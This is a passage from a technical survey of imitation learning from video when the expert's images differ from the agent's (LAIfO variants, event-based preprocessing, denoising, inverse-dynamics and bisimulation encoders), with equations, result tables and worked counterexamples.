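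These results don't directly contradict RILIR's. Behaviour cloning already trains its encoder to predict the right action, so a second action-prediction loss may add little. If the expert is deterministic, the current pose alone determines the action, and predicting it from two frames is almost the same task. RILIR also trains on the agent's more varied behaviour and, unlike behaviour cloning, needs clean and noisy embeddings to be comparable to calculate a reward. Still, the *DMC-VB* results count against treating inverse dynamics as a general solution to visual distractors.

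The evidence for RILIR comes mainly from Li and colleagues' own runs. Later work on visual mismatch, including Giammarino and colleagues' C-LAIfO and the method in *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2025), uses video demonstrations without recorded actions. This removes RILIR's most restrictive requirement, but the encoder can no longer use the expert's actions to learn which differences between images to ignore, so it needs another training signal.

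## Learned invariance against a fixed image transformation: C-LAIfO and EB-LAIfO

C-LAIfO and EB-LAIfO both extend LAIfO, which assumes that the expert's and the agent's images look alike. C-LAIfO, from Giammarino and colleagues, alters images in ways that leave the task unchanged and trains an encoder to give the altered copies similar embeddings. EB-LAIfO, from *Beyond Domain Randomization*, replaces each frame with a map of where the picture has become brighter or darker, using a fixed formula rather than learning what to ignore.

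### Rewarding latent transitions

LAIfO's encoder turns the last few frames into a latent state $z$. The discriminator compares pairs of successive latent states $(z,z')$, so it can evaluate movement without taking the action as input. The policy and the critic also use $z$ as input.

Only the critic's loss trains the encoder. LAIfO blocks the gradients from the policy and the discriminator to avoid biasing the representation towards either side of the adversarial game. Under visual mismatch, blocking the discriminator's gradient also prevents it from making the background more prominent in $z$.

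A theorem in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* justifies imitating in the latent space. Suppose $z$ contains as much information about the physical state as the whole history of images and actions, and the true reward depends only on successive states. Then

$$\bigl|J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\bigr|\le\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}\bigl(\rho_\pi(z,z'),\rho_E(z,z')\bigr).$$

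Here $J$ is the expected discounted total of the true reward and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With $\gamma=0.99$, a distance of 0.01 limits the difference in return to $2R_{\max}$. If rewards are never negative, this is 2 per cent of the highest possible return, and at a distance of 0.5 the bound no longer excludes any return.

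If the true reward also depends on the action, the bound has a second term, a latent-space counterpart of the inverse dynamics disagreement. This term cannot be calculated from video alone.

LAIfO works well when there is no visual mismatch. With 100 expert episodes per task, it reached at least 85 per cent of the expert's score on 11 of 13 Control Suite tasks. On the other two, both with a four-legged robot, it reached 54 and 61 per cent. With only one expert episode, it scored 612 on the running walker task, compared with the expert's 640.

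### Training on altered copies

C-LAIfO adds a contrastive loss that treats altered copies of the same frame as related images. *Imitation from Observation with Bootstrapped Contrastive Learning* (2022) had already combined contrastive learning with imitation from video. Giammarino and colleagues apply this combination to cases where the expert's images differ from the agent's.

For each update, C-LAIfO draws 256 stacks of three frames from the agent's memory and makes two randomly altered copies of each. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the embeddings of two copies of the same stack, the loss is

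$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{\exp\bigl(\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\eta\bigr)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\bigl(\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\eta\bigr)}.$$

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The sum covers the other 511 copies in the batch. The temperature $\eta$, which controls how strongly differences in similarity count, is 1.

An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would have a loss of $\log 511\approx6.24$. If the two copies of each stack had identical embeddings at right angles to all the others, the loss would be about 5.24. Training therefore favors embeddings that leave out what the alterations change, such as brightness, and keep what distinguishes one moment from another, such as the pose.

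The contrastive loss doesn't depend on which of those distinctions matter for control. C-LAIfO therefore also trains the encoder with the critic's loss, as LAIfO does, but computes that loss on altered images. The discriminator receives unaltered images, because Giammarino and colleagues found that altering them made adversarial training unstable.

Both losses use only the agent's images. C-LAIfO passes the expert's frames through the encoder when it trains the discriminator, but it never trains the encoder on them. The alterations therefore have to prepare the encoder for images it wasn't trained on. Random changes in brightness can do this if the expert's lighting differed from the agent's.

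The task is harder when the demonstrations are clean and the agent's frames are noisy, because no image transformation can easily turn noisy frames into clean ones. Adding noise to the expert's frames would be simple, but the expert's frames would also have to be included in the contrastive loss.

### What restores the guarantee

LAIfO's theorem assumes that the expert and the agent share one observation function. Giammarino and colleagues extend it to visual mismatch by splitting each observation into task information $\bar x$, which is the same in both environments, and distractors $\hat x$. Their first proposition assumes that the encoder ignores the distractors and still retains everything the images reveal about the physical state:

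$$z_t=\phi(x_{\le t})=\phi(\bar x_{\le t}),\qquad P(s_t\mid z_t)=P(s_t\mid x_{\le t},a_{<t}).$$

A given $z_t$ then implies the same distribution of physical states in both environments, whatever the policy. The proof uses Bayes' rule and the fact that both the dynamics and the probability of seeing $\bar x_t$ in a given state are the same in the two environments, so the calculation doesn't depend on which environment the images come from. The same holds for pairs of successive states. This leads directly to the paper's second proposition, that LAIfO's bound applies again, including the extra term for rewards that depend on actions.

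SeMAIL's theorem lacked this condition when the agent's videos were new. But the proposition assumes an invariant encoder and doesn't prove that training produces one. If $z$ keeps a constant feature that identifies the environment, as RILIR's embedding could, the total variation distance is 1 for every policy, and the bound is useless even if the agent moves exactly like the expert.

The agent's images must also contain the task information. If a black square hides the walker's legs for several frames, no encoder can recover from those frames the leg positions that clean images like the expert's would show.

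### Lighting, colours and the choice of alterations

Giammarino and colleagues tested C-LAIfO on the Control Suite with 100 expert episodes. In one test, the agent practised in different light from the expert. In three others, the body, the floor or the background looked different, and the full mismatch combined these changes. Training lasted one million steps, or two million for the full mismatch. Their results were as follows:

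| Method | Light | Body | Floor | Background | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-LAIfO | 895 | 779 | 486 | 702 | 509 |
| LAIfO with the same alterations | 65 | 714 | 433 | 315 | 206 |
| DisentanGAIL | 28 | 337 | 76 | 67 | 31 |
| PatchAIL with the same alterations | 18 | 597 | 14 | 30 | 122 |

C-LAIfO had the highest average in every test, and in the lighting test it came close to the expert's score of 950. The most informative comparison is with LAIfO using the same alterations, which differs mainly in lacking the contrastive loss. Adding that loss greatly improved the lighting result. C-LAIfO led by only 65 points on the body test and 53 on the floor test, while scores varied between runs with standard deviations of about 200 to 300. The full mismatch remained difficult for C-LAIfO, which averaged 509 with a standard deviation of 235.

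Giammarino and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed, under five lighting changes of increasing strength. The fifth is the lighting test in the previous table. BYOL is an alternative loss that also compares altered copies of an image.

| Version | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Change 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-LAIfO, altering brightness only | 936 | 808 | 526 | 768 | 895 |
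| BYOL instead of the contrastive loss | 906 | 707 | 696 | 142 | 168 |
| No critic gradient to the encoder | 114 | 49 | – | – | – |
| Brightness, colour and geometric alterations | 816 | 97 | – | – | – |
| No alterations | 641 | 113 | – | – | – |

Without the critic's gradient, the method failed even under the mildest lighting change. Information about which images are copies of each other evidently wasn't enough to produce features an agent could use. BYOL kept up with C-LAIfO under the first three changes, but its performance collapsed under the strongest two. C-LAIfO's score dipped to 526 in the middle of the range, with a standard deviation of 334, which probably means that some runs learned the task and others didn't.

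The choice of alterations mattered almost as much as having a critic gradient. Under the second lighting change, altering only brightness scored 808, while the full set of alterations did no better than using none. The full set includes horizontal and vertical flips and random crops. A flip turns a walker leaning forward into one leaning backward, so the contrastive loss would train the encoder to treat opposite postures as equivalent. Strong colour changes may also take longer to learn.

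Giammarino and colleagues call this reliance on well-chosen alterations the method's main limitation. C-LAIfO's designer has to know how the expert's images are likely to differ, whereas TRAIL's had to know which frames contain no task behaviour.

They also plotted the latent states along their two main directions of variation. With C-LAIfO, expert behaviour from both lighting conditions formed one cluster, separate from random behaviour. An encoder trained on the full mismatch gave a similar plot for an environment it had never seen. These results are encouraging, but the plots can leave out small differences that a discriminator could still use.

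### Replacing images with changes in brightness

EB-LAIfO takes its formula from event cameras, in which each pixel registers an event when its brightness changes by more than a threshold. It calculates similar events from pairs of ordinary video frames, so it needs no special camera.

Let $I_t$ be a pixel's brightness at time $t$, and $L_t=\log I_t$. With a threshold $C$, the new pixel value is

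$$\bar x_t=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if }L_t-L_{t-1}\ge C,\\-1&\text{if }L_t-L_{t-1}\le -C,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose $C=0.2$ and a pixel brightens from 0.40 to 0.60 as the walker's leg moves across it. The table shows the result in four kinds of light. The last two halve the original brightness and add a uniform haze to every pixel.

| Light | Before | After | Change in log brightness | Event |
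|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.405 | +1 |
| Half as bright | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.405 | +1 |
| Half as bright, haze of 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.288 | +1 |
| Half as bright, haze of 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.182 | 0 |

A still walker would produce an empty image under this rule, which would be a serious problem for a task such as standing. EB-LAIfO therefore compares each pixel with its diagonal neighbour in the previous frame, as though the camera had moved by one pixel. Stationary outlines then produce events too, including those in the background, so a bookshelf behind the agent would leave a fixed pattern that a discriminator could use.

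The rest of the pipeline is LAIfO's, applied to stacks of event images. EB-LAIfO has no contrastive loss and doesn't need randomly altered images.

### Which changes the formula removes

*Beyond Domain Randomization* gives two invariance arguments. For a change of lighting $I'=\alpha I+\beta$, the difference in log brightness becomes

$$\log\frac{\alpha I_t+\beta}{\alpha I_{t-1}+\beta}\approx\log\frac{I_t}{I_{t-1}}\qquad\text{if }\alpha I\gg\beta.$$

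Multiplying all brightness values by $\alpha$ has no effect, because $\alpha$ cancels. An added $\beta$ is harmless only if it is small compared with the pixel's own brightness, so dark pixels are the first to lose their events. The haze of 0.3 in the example is too large, since $\alpha I$ is between 0.2 and 0.3. Very bright light can also break the invariance, because a camera records every brightness above its maximum as the same value.

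The other argument concerns a small disturbance $\eta$ to the previous frame. According to the paper, it leaves the event unchanged if

$$C-\left|\log\frac{I_t}{I_{t-1}}\right|>\eta.$$

This condition holds only for pixels that have no event and are far enough from the threshold. A pixel with a log change of 0.25 produces an event at $C=0.2$, and a disturbance of 0.1 could remove it. The formula also adds $\eta$ to brightness but compares $\eta$ with log brightness. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding 0.1 to a pixel at 0.1 doubles it and changes its logarithm by 0.69. This mismatch disappears if $\eta$ stands for a change in log brightness.

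Neither argument covers a recoloured body. When a leg of brightness 0.60 moves over a floor of brightness 0.40, it produces an event of +1. If the expert's leg has a brightness of 0.30, the same movement produces a log change of −0.288 and an event of −1. At 0.45, the leg is too similar to the floor to produce any event.

Even so, recolouring probably becomes easier to handle. A plain floor or wall produces no events whatever its colour, so most of the visual difference disappears and only the outlines of objects can still differ. The encoder then has less to learn, although it isn't guaranteed to become invariant.

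### The same method with different scores

EB-LAIfO scored much higher than C-LAIfO on the Control Suite. On the full mismatch, the scores were 898 and 203, and with a changed background they were 858 and 441. *Beyond Domain Randomization* trained every method for 500,000 steps, less than Giammarino and colleagues had used. C-LAIfO's scores therefore differ between the two papers:

| Mismatch | C-LAIfO, 500,000 steps | C-LAIfO, longer training | EB-LAIfO, 500,000 steps |
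|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 123 | 486 (1 million steps) | 603 |
| Background | 441 | 702 (1 million steps) | 858 |
| Full | 203 | 509 (2 million steps) | 898 |

EB-LAIfO's fourfold lead on the full mismatch is partly due to C-LAIfO's slower learning, but with four times as much training, C-LAIfO closed less than half of the gap. Although comparisons between papers are less reliable than comparisons within one, the extra training in this one favours C-LAIfO, and EB-LAIfO still performs better.

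The evidence is strongest for the full mismatch, where EB-LAIfO's standard deviation over five runs was 48. On the floor test it was 271, which is larger than the 117-point difference between EB-LAIfO and C-LAIfO's longer run. With a changed body, the two methods' final scores were closer, but EB-LAIfO learned faster.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* attributes this advantage to the fixed transformation. C-LAIfO has to learn that colour is irrelevant from many random alterations, while EB-LAIfO removes most colour information before training starts. EB-LAIfO also keeps the features that matter for movement more consistently, because its input doesn't change at random between updates.

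### Opening doors and hammering nails

Both papers also report tests on a simulated hand from Adroit, where the agent receives more help than in the Control Suite tests. Its reward adds a true reward that is rarely available to the discriminator's reward, and its policy also receives readings from the robot's own sensors. The expert's videos show the tasks in different light or colours.

| Method | Practice steps | Door, light | Door, colour | Hammer, light | Hammer, colour |
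|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-LAIfO | 1 million | 111 | 106 | 174 | 177 |
| C-LAIfO | 1 million | 150 | 79 | 99 | 118 |
| LAIfO | 1 million | 35 | 68 | 82 | −2 |
| C-LAIfO | 4 million | 165 | 160 | 183 | 178 |
| LAIfO | 4 million | 106 | 96 | 181 | 103 |

The expert scored 170 on the door tasks and 184 on the hammer tasks. After one million steps, only EB-LAIfO of the two methods was close to the expert on the hammer tasks. On the door tasks, C-LAIfO did better under changed light and EB-LAIfO under changed colours. *Beyond Domain Randomization* calls EB-LAIfO's 27-point lead on the coloured door significant, but with only four runs per method and standard deviations of 48 and 81, the standard error of the difference is about 47 points.

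After four million steps, C-LAIfO nearly matched the expert on all four tasks. These results support using EB-LAIfO when practice is limited, but they don't show that it performs better at the end of training.

The 2025 version of Giammarino and colleagues' paper reports LAIfO's scores after four million steps, but an earlier version lists the same averages and standard deviations as results for C-LAIfO, so it is unclear how much the contrastive loss contributed on these tasks.

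The value of the videos is clearer. DrQ-v2, a reinforcement learning method that used only the true reward and no videos, scored −2.4 on the door task and −1.8 on the hammer task. On a third task, turning a pen, it scored 53 compared with the expert's 73, and the two imitation rewards added only 6 to 11 points.

### Moving backgrounds, noise and missing colours

The tests of C-LAIfO and EB-LAIfO changed lighting and colours. Neither paper tested clean demonstrations when the agent's own observations had a video playing in the background or fresh noise in every frame. Both distractors affect the two methods differently from a constant change of colour.

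A moving background can make C-LAIfO's contrastive loss counterproductive. If the wall behind the walker is always blue, its colour doesn't help distinguish one moment from another, so storing it doesn't lower the loss. With a moving video in the background, the two copies of a moment share a video frame that most other copies in the batch don't have. Storing the video then helps the encoder match the two copies, which lowers the loss. Changing the brightness doesn't prevent this, because the objects in the video remain recognisable.

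White noise creates a similar problem because C-LAIfO makes both copies from the same noisy image, so they start with the same noise pattern. Adding fresh noise to each copy would make this pattern less useful, and replacing the background in each copy would do the same for a video background. Both remedies require the designer to anticipate the distractor, and replacing the background also requires knowing which pixels belong to it.

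EB-LAIfO removes slow changes in brightness. A lamp that dims by 1 per cent per step produces a log change of about 0.01, far below a threshold of 0.2. But a background pixel that goes from 0.40 to 0.50 as a car drives past has a log change of 0.22 and produces an event. Clean demonstrations contain no such events. Because EB-LAIfO removes much of the unchanging scenery but keeps the moving distractor, the agent's images may become even easier for a discriminator to recognise.

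White noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes the log brightness of a pixel at 0.5 vary by about 0.2 in each frame, and the difference between two frames vary by about 0.28. At a threshold of 0.2, nearly half of such pixels would produce an event when nothing had moved. Masks that change from frame to frame are worse, because a pixel's log brightness changes drastically when it turns black or reappears.

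*Beyond Domain Randomization* includes a noise experiment, but the experiment addresses the imperfections of real event cameras. It added Gaussian noise to the log difference before applying the threshold. Performance stayed close to the noise-free level up to a standard deviation of 0.2 and fell at 0.5. The image noise in the example, at 0.28, would lie between these two values.

The experiment also changed the formula, which processes both the expert's and the agent's videos. Noise that appears in both can't identify the agent. The result shows that the policy and discriminator can work with unreliable events, but not what happens when only the agent's images are noisy.

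Both methods can also remove information the task requires. In the TRAIL experiments, a robot had to lift a red block and ignore a blue one. If the blocks have the same shape and brightness, their event images are the same. *Beyond Domain Randomization* acknowledges that EB-LAIfO is unsuitable when appearance provides essential cues.

C-LAIfO has the same problem if its alterations change the hue at random. The critic can't correct this, because it also trains on the altered images. But a designer who knows that colour matters can restrict C-LAIfO's alterations to brightness, whereas EB-LAIfO would need a different formula.

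### Cleaning the agent's images

A third possibility is to translate the agent's cluttered images into clean ones. *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Ying and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SCMA. The method helps a policy trained in a clean environment keep working when distractors appear, and doesn't involve imitating an expert.

SCMA first trains the policy and a world model in the clean environment. The policy then acts in the cluttered environment, where a denoising network $m$ turns each cluttered image $o_t^n$ into a cleaned image $\hat o_t=m(o_t^n)$. The policy and the world model stay fixed while the denoiser learns to minimise

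$$-\log p_{wm}(\hat o_t\mid s_{\le t},a_{<t})-\log q(o_t^n\mid\hat o_t)-\log p_{wm}(r_t\mid s_{\le t},a_{<t}).$$

The first term measures how well the cleaned image matches the world model's prediction given the agent's actions. The states $s$ are the world model's latent states, inferred from the cleaned images. The second term measures how well another network can reconstruct the cluttered image from the cleaned one. Without this term, the denoiser could produce a plausible clean image unrelated to the agent's actual pose. The last term measures how well the world model can predict the true reward from the cleaned images.

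This training doesn't require pairs of clean and cluttered images, but without them the correct translation is ambiguous. Zhou and colleagues prove that their matching objective has the same minimum for every translation that fits the observed distributions equally well. In a simplified case without time or actions, four equally common clean images could correspond to four cluttered ones in 4! = 24 ways. Actions rule out many false translations, and rewards can rule out more. For example, if two poses are equally common but only one earns a reward, swapping them increases the denoiser's loss.

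The theory assumes that each clean image has exactly one cluttered version, and that no two clean images share it. A constant change of colour usually meets this condition, but a background video doesn't, because the same pose can appear in front of many video frames. The second term may then encourage the denoiser to hide traces of the video in the cleaned image, since the other network can't otherwise rebuild the background.

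SCMA still worked well with background videos when it had access to the true reward, averaging 841 across five Control Suite tasks, compared with 317 without the reward term. Zhou and colleagues explain that rewards help the denoiser focus on small but important objects, such as the ball in a ball-catching task. SCMA with rewards averaged 895 when a quarter of each image was masked at random.

They also took a denoiser trained with one policy and used it with another, SGQN, without retraining SGQN. SGQN's average score on the masked images rose from 276 to 519. This is useful for a similarity reward because it suggests a denoiser can work with a network it wasn't trained with. SGQN still did much worse than the first policy, possibly because it was more sensitive to small errors in the cleaned images.

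A discriminator could calculate a similarity reward by comparing the cleaned agent images with the expert's clean ones, much as XIPER translates the agent's frames before scoring them. But the imitating agent has no true reward, so SCMA would have to work without its third term. A discriminator's reward would probably be a poor substitute, as it was for TIA.

The world model would also need clean recordings of poor behaviour, with the actions. If it were trained only on an expert standing, a fallen walker would fit its predictions badly. The denoiser could improve the fit by drawing the walker upright, and the agent would then earn a high reward for lying on the floor.

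Even an accurate denoiser leaves small traces, such as slightly blurred edges, that a discriminator could use to tell the agent's images from the expert's. Passing the expert's images through the same denoiser would leave similar traces in both sets, provided the denoiser handles clean images well.

If the agent can practise in the clean environment, a simpler way to use SCMA is to train the agent to imitate there, where its images match the expert's, and then adapt the finished policy to the distractors. The similarity reward is never computed between a clean image and a cluttered one, though the adaptation still works much better with a true reward.

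## When the action signal misses what the task needs: tests from 2025 and 2026

SeMAIL keeps the part of the image that the agent's actions control, and RILIR's encoder keeps the information that reveals which action was taken between two successive images. Neither principle refers to the task, so an encoder trained on actions alone can lose something the task depends on, or keep a distractor that moves with the robot.

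### Reaching for the wrong target

In the Control Suite's Reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target whose position changes between episodes. The motor commands move the arm but never the target. An inverse dynamics model can usually work out the command from two successive images of the arm, so seeing the target doesn't help it. An encoder that learns only from this model's loss therefore gets no training signal to represent the target.

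Suppose the target is on the left in half of the episodes and on the right in the other half, and the expert always reaches it. A second agent always reaches for the opposite side, so its true score is zero, but it still reaches left and right equally often, with exactly the expert's movements. If the embedding contains only the arm, the agent and the expert have the same occupancy. The best discriminator then outputs one half everywhere, and every frame earns $\log 2$, the same as for perfect imitation. Optimal transport fails in the same way if it compares each attempt with the most similar demonstration, because every wrong reach has a demonstration with the same arm movements.

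If the policy also uses this embedding, it gets no information about the target either. It can only guess, so it succeeds half the time, but its similarity reward is as high as it would be for perfect imitation.

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, show that an encoder can almost completely drop what actions don't control. They train it to infer the action from successive embeddings and to predict the next embedding. In one test, the images contained a dot that the actions moved and another that moved at random. Nearly all the variation in the 64-dimensional embedding lay along two directions, matching the two coordinates of the controlled dot. In another test, the actions could move a triangle but not rotate it. Images decoded from the embedding showed the triangle as a blur averaged over its orientations. Losing the orientation is ideal if it is a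 distractor, but not if a robot has to grasp the triangle by one corner.

The encoder may keep a stationary target by accident, because a target that stays still is perfectly predictable. The random dot, by contrast, makes the next embedding harder to predict, so the second loss discourages the encoder from keeping it.

An action-based encoder can also capture less information about objects that the agent moves only indirectly. In a task where the agent pushes a block, a linear readout of its embedding explained 66 per cent of the variance in the block's orientation, compared with 93 per cent for an encoder trained with a regulariser that didn't use actions. Planning on that task still succeeded about equally often with either encoder. On a three-dimensional task with a cube, planning succeeded 84 per cent of the time with the action-based encoder and 59 per cent with the other.

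### When inverse models suffice for control

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, call a representation sufficient if any two states it merges have the same value for every action under the best policy. They write the inverse dynamics objective as

$$I(A_t;Z_{t+k}\mid Z_t)=H(A_t\mid Z_t)-H(A_t\mid Z_t,Z_{t+k}),$$

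where $H$ measures uncertainty. The objective is high when the later representation $Z_{t+k}$ removes much of the uncertainty about the action $A_t$. They prove that maximising it doesn't guarantee sufficiency, even if the representation must also predict the immediate reward.

The reaching arm shows why the extra requirement falls short. When the arm is in the middle, it receives no reward, whether the target is on the left or the right. A representation can merge these two states and still predict every immediate reward correctly, even though the best action differs between them. In Rakelly and colleagues' counterexample, a small problem with deterministic transitions, such a representation yielded half of the best possible return.

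Another test of the objective used a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. Each encoder was trained on 50,000 steps of random play, then frozen, and an agent learned from its output and the true reward. The agent using the inverse dynamics encoder learned more slowly and ended with a lower score. The fruit's position was also hard to recover from that encoder's embedding. The disadvantage grew when ten coloured circles appeared at random in the background.

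Representations learned by predicting the next one from the current one and the action, while keeping them informative, are sufficient for every reward. But this objective retains everything predictable, so it has to keep a background video that plays predictably, although it can discard white noise that is redrawn at every step.

An encoder trained to predict the action between two successive frames can fail to distinguish different states, even in the controllable part of the world. Suppose an arm has six positions in a row and can move one step left, move one step right or stay. The encoder labels the positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Each action can still be identified from two successive labels, since 3 followed by 1, for example, always means a move to the right. But the first and fourth positions share a label, so a similarity reward would treat them as the same.

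A multi-step inverse model predicts the first action from two frames several steps apart. If an arm starts in the first position and is in the fourth three steps later, it must have begun by moving right, but if it is back in the first position, it may have begun by staying put. The encoder must therefore represent the two positions differently. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) proves that, under its assumptions, this method recovers the full control-endogenous state, the part of the world that actions affect. In its robot-arm experiment, a one-step model merged three distant arm positions, as the theory predicts, while the multi-step method separated all of them. The reaching target lies outside the control-endogenous state, so using frames further apart doesn't recover it.

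### What a critic or expert actions can repair

RILIR also trains its encoder with the critic's loss, which requires predicting more than the immediate reward. Suppose the arm is in the middle and needs 20 steps to reach the left side, where it can earn a single reward of 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, moving left is worth 0.82 if the target is on the left and nothing if it is on the right. A critic that can't distinguish the two cases does best by predicting the average, 0.41, with a mean squared error of about 0.17. Adding the target's position to the embedding removes that error, so the critic's loss trains the encoder to include that position.

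This repair requires the true reward. An imitating agent's critic predicts a similarity reward, and if the embedding contains only the arm, that reward is the same for both targets. Encoding the target would then not reduce the critic's error, so the critic loss doesn't train the encoder to include it. A newly initialised encoder usually contains some information about the target, so training may never reach this state, but the loss doesn't rule it out. Li and colleagues' ablations of RILIR don't show whether training reaches it, because they removed the inverse dynamics objective and the discriminator reward but not the critic loss.

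The expert's actions are a more direct source of information. From the middle, the expert's command is −1 when the target is on the left and +1 when it is on the right. A cloned policy without access to the target's position does best by predicting 0, which gives a squared error of 1 every time. With access to the position, it can eliminate this error. RILIR starts from a cloned policy. If the cloning loss also trains the encoder, it could lead the embedding to encode the target's position, though later training might remove that information.

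Expert data can only help with features that vary in the demonstrations. If the target is on the left in all of them, a policy can predict every action without using the target's position.

### Distractors that move with the robot

A camera mounted on the robot creates the opposite error. When the robot moves right, the whole background shifts left in the image, so the background reveals the action. Suppose the movement can be estimated from the visible part of the arm with a standard error of 0.5 pixels, and from the background, which fills more of the image, with a standard error of 0.1 pixels. The best combined estimate gives the background 96 per cent of the weight. An inverse dynamics loss then trains the encoder to represent the pattern on the wall. If the expert's wall was plain, the agent's embeddings contain a pattern that is missing from the expert's.

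A shadow can do more damage because it depends on the pose. Suppose the walker's embedding has one number for its height and another for the length of its shadow. The expert stands in diffuse light with no shadow. In the learning environment, a standing walker casts a shadow of length 1.0 and a fallen one a shadow of length 0.2. If standing and lying differ by 0.8 in height, the squared distances from the expert are

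$$\text{standing: }0^2+1.0^2=1.00,\qquad\text{lying: }0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68.$$

The fallen walker gets the higher reward in every episode, because the shadow always follows the body.

Ivashkov and colleagues warn of a related problem when the policy that collected the data was biased. For example, if a human operator starts the robot whenever a status lamp lights up, the lamp predicts the action even though the action has no effect on the lamp. The encoder may then keep information about the lamp.

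### Inferring actions from video

The problem is worse when the training data contain no actions. Latent action learning is meant to infer them from video. One network compresses the change between two observations into a vector, the latent action, and a second network predicts the later observation from the earlier one and this vector. The most useful vector for this prediction describes what the robot did if nothing else moves, but it may describe the background video instead if one is playing.

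Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, measured the effect on four Control Suite tasks. They recorded 5,000 expert trajectories per task and rendered them with and without distractors (60 background videos, camera shake and changes in body colour). They trained a policy by cloning to predict latent actions from images, then trained a small decoder to translate these into motor commands, using at most 128 trajectories with true actions, about 2.5 per cent of the data. A score of 1 matches the return of a policy cloned from all the true actions on the same kind of images, so the scores account for distractors making the images harder to read.

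All the methods worked well without distractors, but when distractors were added, the existing method, LAPO, did worse than cloning the few labelled trajectories. An improved version, LAOM, recovered the true actions eight times more accurately, measured by the error of a linear readout, but only about doubled LAPO's score.

Part of the improvement came from enlarging the latent action from 128 numbers to 8,192. The larger vector has room for both the robot's action and the distracting video, so the cloned policy has to predict both. A smaller vector performs worse because the video accounts for more of the change between images than the robot's action does, and takes up the limited space first. When Nikulin and colleagues cut the vector to 64 numbers, LAOM lost 63 per cent of its performance.

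They then used the same few labelled trajectories earlier, while the latent actions were still being learned, by also training the latent actions to predict the true ones. The average score rose about fourfold to 0.44, nearly half of what full labelling achieves, so LAOM had scored roughly 0.1 without this supervision. With supervision, cutting the latent action vector to 64 numbers reduced performance by only 16 per cent.

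The scarcity of labels matters less for an agent learning by trial and error, because it can record all its own actions. The difficulty is that its labels would come from the noisy environment, while the expert's unlabelled video would come from the clean one. In these experiments, the labelled and unlabelled trajectories came from the same visual setting. Labels also transferred poorly between robots with different bodies. After pretraining on three robots, supervision with labels from a fourth helped, but the result was no better than training a policy from scratch by behavioural cloning on those labels.

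LAOM's representation would also make a poor basis for a similarity reward, because a decoder could reconstruct the background videos from it even when LAOM was trained with true actions. The decoder did not recover the background or the robot's colour from the representation of an inverse dynamics model trained on true actions. This supports RILIR's choice of features, though the inverse model generalised less well than supervised LAOM when predicting actions against unfamiliar background videos.

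### Keeping what predicts reward

Bisimulation defines relevance through reward instead of control. It groups histories of observations and actions that are interchangeable for the task. If $H$ and $H'$ belong to the same group, then for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

$$R(H,a)=R(H',a),\qquad P(G\mid H,a)=P(G\mid H',a).$$

Both histories must lead to the same distribution of immediate rewards and the same probability of reaching each group at the next step.

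For the reaching arm, this definition correctly allows two histories to share a group if they differ only in the background video. When the arm is in the middle, it also correctly separates histories with a left-hand target from those with a right-hand target. Both give the same immediate reward, but moving left leads towards a rewarded group if the target is on the left and away from it if the target is on the right.

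VIBES, the method of Freed and colleagues, discards distractors by limiting the capacity of its latent state. To keep that state from losing what the task needs, VIBES trains a second network, the adversary, to predict the next latent state from the full history. If the adversary predicts better than a model that receives only the current latent state and action, the latent state has lost information, and training pushes the encoder to restore it.

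The agents trained on six tasks with four background videos, camera movement and colour changes, and were tested with four other videos. The table gives average returns over at least five training runs. HRSSM is an earlier method that combines bisimulation with masked images, and CoRe keeps whatever is predictable from the recent past.

| Method | Average of six tasks | Reacher | Walker, walk |
|---|---|---|---|
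| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 574 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 | 556 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction instead | 417 | 360 | 639 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 598 | 611 |
| CoRe | 586 | 340 | 744 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 | 547 |

VIBES had the highest average, although CoRe was significantly better on the walking task. VIBES had its largest lead on Reacher, where Freed and colleagues suggest that other methods represent the target poorly because they emphasise what the actions influence. That explanation fits the counterexample, but the table doesn't prove it. The reconstruction variant also has to predict reward but still scored only 360 on Reacher, so competition for space in the latent state probably matters too.

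VIBES's latent states still retain some information about the background. On a cube-lifting task with 88 possible indoor scenes, Freed and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of each latent state. With VIBES, 8 per cent of the neighbours came from the same scene, compared with 41 per cent for DreamerV3. If the scene had no influence, the figure would be about 1 per cent.

An imitating agent is given no reward to predict, and a similarity reward is a risky substitute because it can change with the background. Bisimulation doesn't group histories that have different rewards, so a method that followed its definition exactly with such a reward would have to keep information about the background.

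### Letting people mark what matters

A person who demonstrates a task usually knows which objects matter. *CIVIL* collects this knowledge through small printed markers, which people attach to objects before the demonstration, and spoken descriptions such as "pick up the cup". Its training has two phases. In the first, part of the embedding has to match the positions of the markers. The rest learns from the expert's actions, using images in which software has blacked out everything except the marked or mentioned objects. In the second phase, another encoder learns to produce the same embedding from the full image:

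$$\lVert f(x,y')-c(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

Here $x$ is the robot's own joint state, $y$ the full image, $y'$ the blacked-out image, $f$ the first encoder and $c$ the second. After training, the robot needs neither markers nor speech.

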